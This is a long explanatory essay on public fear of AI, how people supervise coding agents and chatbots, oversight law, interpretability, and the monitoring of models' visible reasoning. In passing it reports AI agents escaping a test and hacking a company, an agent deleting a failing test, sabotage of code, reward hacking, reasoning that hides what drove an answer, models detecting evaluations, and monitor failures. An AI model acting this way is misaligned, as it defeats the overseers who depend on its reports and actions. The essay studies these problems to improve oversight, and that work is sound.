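AI has many of the same qualities. It is new and hard to see into, some of its makers warn of catastrophe, and most people had no part in the decision to build it. From Slovic's findings, we would expect people to see AI as risky and want it regulated, and polls show that they do. We would expect this whether or not AI was dangerous, so the findings explain the fear without showing that it is mistaken. Death figures, which were a good guide to the risks of bicycles, are little help with a technology whose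 worst accidents may not have happened yet.

Slovic also noticed that an accident can alarm people far more than its death toll would suggest if it seems to signal worse to come. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody at the time, yet it transformed the nuclear industry. In 2020, Neri and Cozman applied a related theory, the social amplification of risk, to Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that posts linking AI to existential risk became common only in late 2014, and attributed the change to public statements by experts rather than any disaster.

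### Whether knowing and using AI helps

If people fear AI partly because it is unfamiliar, using it should make them less afraid. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that asked 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026 what effect AI would have over the next ten years. The survey counted people as "heavy" users if they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

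| Expect a negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The US overall** | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| **Education and skills** | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| **Children's safety online** | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| **Personal privacy and data security** | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much less pessimistic than others about education, where they can see what a chatbot does, but just as pessimistic about privacy, perhaps because people don't learn where their data goes or gain a new way to protect it by using a chatbot.

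Using AI may not have made people less gloomy about it, since people who already like AI probably use it more. Americans have also become more negative about AI as more of them say they know about it. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while the share who believed AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the last year. Young adults use AI more than older people and are more negative about it. In the Annenberg survey, 37% of those under 30 were heavy users, compared with 21% of those aged 65 or over, and 47% of the younger group expected AI to harm the country, compared with 30% of the older group.

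Using AI may also add less to people's knowledge than they think. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and all adults got 48%, about the score expected from guessing. Daily users were also about as likely as adults overall to be worried about AI (48% compared with half). The participants came from a non-random online panel, which affects the exact percentages more than the similarity between the groups in scores and worry.

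There is some evidence that people who use AI are more hopeful about it, but little evidence that using it makes them feel more in control. The best test of whether knowing about AI makes people feel more in control is Pew's survey of experts, who wanted more control about as often as everyone else.

### How wording and news change the results

Small changes in a question's wording can affect survey results more than months of news. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) mentions that 71% of Americans said in mid-May that AI was moving too fast. On a similar question about three weeks later, roughly 65% said so (71% of Democrats, 59% of Independents and 66% of Republicans). Changing the answer options can have an even larger effect. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), published by an advocacy group, support for banning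 local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when people could choose safety standards instead.

AIPI also found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 or over, but the Associated Press, Pew and Gallup all found young adults more negative. The results may differ because AIPI surveyed voters and the others surveyed all adults. The pollsters may also have asked about different worries, since a young person may fear for their career and an older person for the country.

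News about AI seems to have changed public opinion little by September 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked into another company. By September, AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed those calls. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. In the Associated Press poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, almost the same as the 63% who had told Pew in February that it was advancing too quickly. Perhaps the news confirmed what most people already thought.

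Even a perfectly worded survey question would measure only how much control people feel they have. If a new law let patients refuse AI in their care, those who hadn't heard of it would give the same answer as before, although they had gained some control. More patients might report having a say if their clinic added a consent box to its forms, even if the clinic ignored what they ticked.

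## Usage records: how people supervise AI systems in practice

Usage records, unlike surveys, show what people do when they are nominally in charge. People had trouble supervising capable machines long before AI agents. By the 1980s, automatic controllers were running chemical plants and flying aircraft while people monitored them in case something went wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why this arrangement often works badly.

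### Watching, checking and taking over

Automation leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought people were bad at watching because even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

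People who take over from an automated system are out of practice. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but one who has only been watching may overshoot in one direction and then the other. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the process was behaving. Someone who answers an alarm has no time for that, and the job is harder than usual because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge argues that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

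Checking the machine's decisions may be harder still. A company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator can't follow them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. A coding agent that works around an error without reporting it can do the same.

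Taking over from a coding agent is easier than taking over a chemical plant, because an engineer can usually stop the agent and restore an earlier version of the program. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping was simple and cheap. But checking the agent's work is probably no easier than monitoring a plant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a person who approves an agent's steps must judge each one as an expert would while remembering the agent's plan, its goals and what it has already done. Current interfaces do little to help that person.

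### What users of coding agents do

Much of the evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can approve everything automatically. They can also interrupt the agent during a "turn", which lasts from when it starts working until it stops. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

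| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| **Sessions with full automatic approval** | about 20% | over 40% |
| **Turns that the user interrupts** | about 5% | about 9% |

One reading is that users' attention wanes after hundreds of uneventful sessions and they stop checking, much as Bainbridge would have predicted. They may interrupt more because an agent that no longer stops for permission gets further before anyone notices a problem.

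Anthropic favours a second reading, in which users learn to let the agent work without approving each routine step, and to step in when it matters. On this reading, new users interrupt less because they can already stop an action by refusing permission.

Users interrupt agents for different reasons, not only to correct them. Anthropic found that in 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% figure holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about three out of 100 turns.

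Anthropic also gives reasons why the figures might change even if people supervise no better or worse. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and new users start with manual approval because it is the default. People who disliked the agent probably also stopped using it long before their 750th session, by which point automatic approval had passed 40%.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff reduced their interventions from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while their AI agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that they intervened less because they had less need to. But among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in at most 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

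A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users who seemed expert in the task delegated more, with each instruction setting off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Novices' sessions ended in what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate expertise.

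This fits Chin and colleagues' view that people can give up control of the details and still control the result. However, Claude itself rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a smooth session could have raised both ratings. Anthropic also sells the product and did not track what happened to the code afterwards.

Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. People were therefore still involved in most of them, although the figures don't show how carefully they checked.

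### Why a 93% approval rate settles little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests. It also warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. The 93% rate is compatible with both excellent and useless oversight, so it doesn't prove that approval fatigue is occurring.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and a user refuses 70. If the user refuses at random, each harmful request has a 7% chance of being refused, so the user stops 0.7 harmful requests on average, while a careful user who also refuses 70 might stop nine.

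| | Requests refused | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random refusals** | 70 | 0.7 on average | 69.3 on average | 93% |
| **Careful refusals** | 70 | 9 | 61 | 93% |
| **Perfect judgement** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 99% |

Someone who judged every request correctly would approve even more requests than Anthropic's users do. Interpreting an approval rate requires knowing how many requests were harmful and how many of the harmful ones users refused.

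Anthropic did measure this for "auto mode", which replaces most permission requests with automatic checks by a language model. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. In tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, which Anthropic treats as its false-alarm rate. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. At those rates, it would stop about eight of the 10 harmful requests in the example and about four of the 990 harmless ones.

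With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the checker may be worse at catching. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than approving everything but arguably less safe than carefully reviewing every action.

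The checker also brings back the problem of taking over from the agent. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and leaves the decision to the user, who may not have paid attention for an hour. The user then has to work out what the agent was trying to do before deciding whether to allow it.

### Faults that pass the tests

Researchers can measure how many faults overseers miss by planting the faults themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in checks didn't catch. Participants knew that passing the checks guaranteed only that basic functions worked. They could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

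They fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, and seeing their results halfway through did not make their confidence more accurate.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Among people who caught one hidden defect and missed the other, the average rating was 0.93 points higher for the task where they caught it. They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. An overseer might therefore learn more by asking whether they checked as carefully as usual than by asking whether they are sure the work is right.

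Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed. This counts against the idea that people learn where to direct their oversight just by using agents, though the sample was small and participants reported their own experience.

A visible failure may sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a faultless task came between the failure and the defect. These groups are too small to show how quickly attention fades. A third of the tasks in this experiment had hidden defects. If a good agent leaves them far less often, Bainbridge's argument suggests that people will be even less likely to look for them.

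For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced professional developers. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched agents work. They put most of their effort into writing instructions, planning the task with the agent and reviewing the code afterwards. One read every line, while others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, even though they could set limits in advance.

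To save time in review, some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but tests can miss hidden defects. Others assumed that the agent had done what its plan described, though a model's account of its own work may be inaccurate. Each correction also requires more checking, because the agent may change other parts of the code while fixing one.

### Supervising several agents at once

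For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three. Most had started running several agents to fill the time spent waiting for a single one, but all 14 found that coordinating and monitoring them took real effort. They forgot what they had asked each agent to do, and sometimes discovered that one had been waiting for their reply while they worked with another.

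Long and colleagues also cite estimates that coding agents produce 33.9 to 46.8 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while an adult reads about 5.3. By these estimates, one agent writes six to nine times as fast as a person can read. If three agents wrote continuously, a person who did nothing but read could take in at most about 5% of their output. Supervising the agents doesn't require reading everything they write, but someone has to choose which parts to read.

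Long and colleagues built a dashboard to help developers supervise several AI agents at once. It plans which tasks can run side by side, summarizes each agent's work and flags agents that need attention. Sixteen developers did similar tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised one more agent at their busiest, and reported less effort in keeping track. They did not report a significant increase in control, or in success at redirecting the agents. Sixteen people may be too few to detect a modest improvement, but the result makes sense, because a developer who can see which agent is stuck still has to understand the code well enough to decide what the agent should do instead. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found that agents didn't get back on track even with the right information, so the developer had to stop them and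 start again.

People may not check carefully after an alert either. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. Even when a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Heavy supervision can also be tiring. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 American workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity. The risk was highest among people who used several tools or oversaw several agents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that people with this fatigue reported 39% more major errors, and that workers felt most productive with three AI tools. These are workers'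 own reports from a single survey, so they can't show that AI caused the errors. People with demanding jobs may use more AI tools, and the jobs themselves may cause the fatigue and mistakes.

Most of the people Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three or fewer agents, while the engineer from earlier sections runs ten. One interviewee described handing work to 20 cloud sessions, but only small, separate issues.

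### When giving up control is pleasant

Chatbot users also decide how much judgement to hand over to AI, though they don't usually think of themselves as supervisors. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to it.

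Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot could seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, the chatbot told users that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them. In another kind, users asked what to say to a romantic partner, and the chatbot wrote a complete script and told them when to send it. They then came back for the next one. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

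Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential, and in those where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users showed signs, often by expressing regret, of having acted against their own values. Some said "it wasn't me" about messages the chatbot had drafted.

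This suggests that losing control can be pleasant as long as people don't notice it. Someone who asks whether their partner is manipulative gets a confident answer and no longer has to decide alone. The ratings resemble those in the pen-and-target experiment, where a false green light made people feel in control of a hit that never happened. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the user's loop of sensing, deciding and intervening has failed at sensing, because the user is responding to a situation that doesn't exist.

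The two definitions can classify the same person differently. Someone who adopts a chatbot's values and then pursues them effectively is in control by Chin and colleagues' definition but disempowered by Sharma and colleagues'. Under either definition, deferring to a chatbot is not enough to count as disempowerment. A person who lets it choose a recipe, or follows its good advice about a tax form, may be getting what they want.

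Sharma and colleagues urge caution about the ratings. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. Those who leave ratings may not be typical users. The language model that classified the conversations sometimes made mistakes, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would miss any later regret. Results may also differ for other companies' chatbots. Because of these limits, the data can't show that people prefer to lose control, though they do show that high ratings are poor evidence that users kept it.

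Developers often use people's ratings to shape how a model behaves, so a developer who rewarded whatever earned a thumbs up might encourage such conversations without meaning to. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

### What the law asks of overseers

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to oversee it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly,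 and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act took effect in August 2024, but it gave companies longer to meet these duties. The original deadlines were August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

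In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. They often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they override good advice as well as bad. The policies can also make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person is nominally checking it, and let the agency and the vendor blame that person when it fails. Green would instead require agencies to show in advance that using the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit their case to public review.

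Article 14 names automation bias, so its drafters knew about part of this problem. But knowing about a weakness may not be enough to correct it. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew that the automatic checks were limited and still missed most of the hidden defects. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly argue that the AI Act and related guidance assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice.

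A defender of Article 14 could reply that the duty falls first on the provider. If nobody can oversee a system effectively, the provider has broken the rules and must redesign it. This argument holds only if regulators measure whether oversight is effective. They could plant known errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and count how many the overseers catch. They could also measure the overseer's ΔP, the difference the person makes, by comparing outcomes with and without an overseer.

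Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer. It would prefer regulators to ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest here, since an approval rule would make its product more tedious to use. But Bainbridge reached a similar view of forced attention decades earlier, and the example of the 1,000 requests shows that a record of approvals proves little, since a company could satisfy such a rule with an overseer who refuses 70 requests at random.

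## Technical tests of how much overseers can see

An engineer who reviews a coding agent's work can see the commands it ran, the code it wrote and often a summary of its reasoning. The company that trained the model can also see every weight and every number the network computes. Burrell traced opacity to secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge or the system's own complexity, and the company's greater access helps to distinguish these causes. For example, if an agent deleted a failing test, the cause is complexity if the company's own researchers can't work out why, and secrecy if they know but don't tell anyone.

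### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms people can understand, how a neural network turns its input into its output. The network is made of simple units called neurons, each of which passes on a number called its activation. Researchers have plenty of data because they can record every activation.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that developers did not understand how their own AI systems worked, which he thought was almost unprecedented in the history of technology. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another. Anthropic's information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* states more bluntly that "nobody understands how large language models work".

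The essay also described an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. So people can find a fault in a model without understanding the rest of it, at least when they know it has one. Amodei hoped that by 2027 interpretability tools would reliably detect most problems.

The obvious place to start is with single neurons, but for years this looked unpromising because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, therefore looked for better units. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of many neurons as a sum:

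a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here a is the list of the neurons' activations at one moment. Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps the sum close to a while pushing most of the f's to zero, so only a few features describe any one moment. Bricken and colleagues extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons, including features for DNA sequences and legal language.

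The sum used in this method is only approximate, so it leaves out some of what the network does. The usual overall scores for such features can also look good even when a network's weights are random and it has learned nothing.

More recent work suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model (one whose weights anyone can download) have one main job. The estimate treats positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron can have a different job for each.

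In November 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This makes a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text less confusing, because the text the model is reading usually shows which concept is involved.

These findings weaken the claim that a network's parts are unreadable, though Cammarata's figure comes from one model and may not hold for the largest models.

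### From neurons to decisions

Explaining a model's decision requires tracing how its parts affected each other on that occasion. Knowing what each part does isn't enough, just as someone who knew the job of every employee at a bank couldn't explain why it refused a particular loan without knowing who handled the application, what each person passed on, and whose objection settled the matter.

Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control how a model matched verbs to their subjects, a very simple task. If those neurons were typical of the model Cammarata studied, about 90 would have one main job and ten would need closer inspection. Researchers would then have to work out how the 100 interact. A list of what each neuron does also leaves out attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

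The best evidence for an explanation comes from changing something inside the network and correctly predicting the result. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas that led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model had identified the state as an intermediate step, which a label on a neuron could not have shown.

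Their method satisfactorily explained the model's behaviour on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse. A coding agent that wrote 40 tokens per second would make 144,000 passes through the network in an hour, one for each token. Automatic tracing of the kind Arora and colleagues built will speed up the analysis, but someone would still have to decide which passes mattered.

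Most overseers don't need a complete explanation, as the limits of the good regulator theorem suggest. The engineer wants to know what would have stopped the agent from deleting the test, and may find out by rerunning the task with a clearer instruction. Interpretability matters more when rerunning the task can't answer the question, such as when a model behaves well in every test and its developer wants to know whether it would also behave well elsewhere.

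### Reading what the model writes

Tracing a decision through the network is slow, so overseers often read the model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem. If the agent wrote "the simplest way to make the tests pass is to remove this one" before deleting the file, an overseer could stop it in time. Both people and monitoring AI models can read this text without special tools.

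Visible reasoning is useful partly because of how language models are built. For each token a model writes, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. The last layer's output can return to the first layer only as text the model has written. Suppose a network has 100 layers, and each can do one step of a calculation whose steps must follow in order. The model can complete at most 100 steps without writing anything down, so a 300-step calculation would require it to write down intermediate results at least twice.

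*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that models have to write out their reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks. It also argues that the most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, would require advanced planning and reasoning. If both claims hold, the most dangerous plans should leave a written trace. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that reading this reasoning has already helped catch models that exploited flaws in how their training rewarded them, but warns that this source of information may be fragile.

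The argument doesn't imply that a model's written reasoning records everything that affects its answer. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Following a hint takes little reasoning, so a model can do it without writing about it. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the original test were faithful by other measures.

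Giving a monitor more text can also make it worse. Exame reports a simulated security test in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's violations. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not disclose how many records it compared or why the monitor did worse. In other experiments, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not, so the value of reading it seems to depend on the task and the monitor.

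### How much a model can do without writing

The argument for reading visible reasoning weakens if models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured this with 14 models released between 2019 and 2026. They gave the models questions from 43 sets, covering subjects such as mathematics and coding, and made them answer without any written working. For each question they measured or estimated how long a person would take. They then fitted a curve for the chance of success, which can be written as

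p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to solve a question, b sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer, and h is the "time horizon", the question length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5, h was about three minutes. If b were 1, the model would solve 75% of one-minute questions and 20% of 12-minute ones, so the horizon isn't a sharp limit.

Ward and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every 373 days, with a plausible range of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 25 minutes by 2030. They thought three minutes of human reasoning might be enough for a single choice, such as whether to follow an instruction, but probably not for a complex long-term plan.

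The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, found a much larger jump (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for earlier models. At the rate Ward and colleagues measured, that increase would have taken about 2.8 years.

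The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Ward and colleagues mixed many kinds of task, while AISI used only mathematics problems, and mathematics has been one of the models' strongest subjects. Still, AISI's own comparison between models shows a large change. The minutes describe how hard a problem is for a person, not how long the model spent on it. Both studies measure how much reasoning a model could do without leaving any text for an overseer to read, but neither shows that a model concealed anything.

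In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to continue text. If better pretraining causes the ability, developers can't prevent it just by not penalising honest reasoning in later training. They would have to accept a weaker model, find other ways to see what models are doing, or design models that rely more on written reasoning.

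*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that monitoring has since become less dependable in several respects. Mills's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects models' thoughts to become harder to monitor.

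Overseers still have records of what an agent did, so "unknowable" is too strong a word. AISI considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But one researcher cited by Mills says agents generate too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. The person in charge may therefore see only an AI monitor's verdict, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

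Tests can also misrepresent ordinary use, because models often recognise them. Exame describes an OpenAI study that checked how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions studied. This is a serious problem for tests of whether a model behaves well, but it matters less for the mathematics results, because suspecting a test doesn't help a model solve a problem that is too hard for it.

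### What companies choose not to show

Some opacity has nothing to do with neural networks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how fast a company's research is going, an ordinary business question with ordinary evidence. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

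METR spent about 11 weeks on the assessment. Its evidence included scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to its description quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised METR.

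METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can read METR's main conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

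Anthropic said its aim was to remove information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work". He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap and increase the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument for not publishing research methods, even though Anthropic also profits from keeping them secret, but it is a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator who would keep them confidential.

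It is weaker still for summary judgements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public version of a report from August with a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. Disclosing that uncertainty would have given rivals little help. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

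Outsiders could reason well from everything available to them and still reach the wrong conclusion about AI progress, because some models are unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models' scores make that argument hard to defend.

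Companies can reveal more when they want to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But access may come with conditions. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process its models' full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

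| | Developers | Outside evaluators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unreleased models** | Full access | Some access, by agreement | What companies and evaluators disclose |
| **Raw visible reasoning** | All of it | Some, with conditions | Usually a summary, except for open models |
| **Data on the pace of research** | All of it | Most of what METR asked Anthropic for | METR's main conclusions and some figures |
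| **Why a model made a particular choice** | Partial explanations | Partial explanations | Mostly the model's own account |

### What more knowledge and disclosure would change

Publishing METR's full report would let other experts check the work, and people without technical knowledge could then see whether those experts agreed. Most readers would still need an expert to interpret the report, and the experts themselves were unsure. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detail.

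Learning more about AI could make it seem more or less opaque, depending on what a person already believes. Someone who thinks of a language model as a sealed box might be reassured to learn that researchers can identify what many neurons do and sometimes change an answer in a predictable way. But a person who assumes that developers can explain everything their models do would learn otherwise.

The surveys described earlier didn't ask people which kind of opacity bothers them, so it is only possible to estimate how much of the feeling disclosure would remove. Disclosure could remove nearly all of the feeling that comes from not knowing where companies and public bodies use AI, such as whether a clinic does. It could also answer most questions about which models exist and what a company's own tests have found. It would help less with questions about how fast AI is improving, because even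 people with access to the data disagree about what it means.

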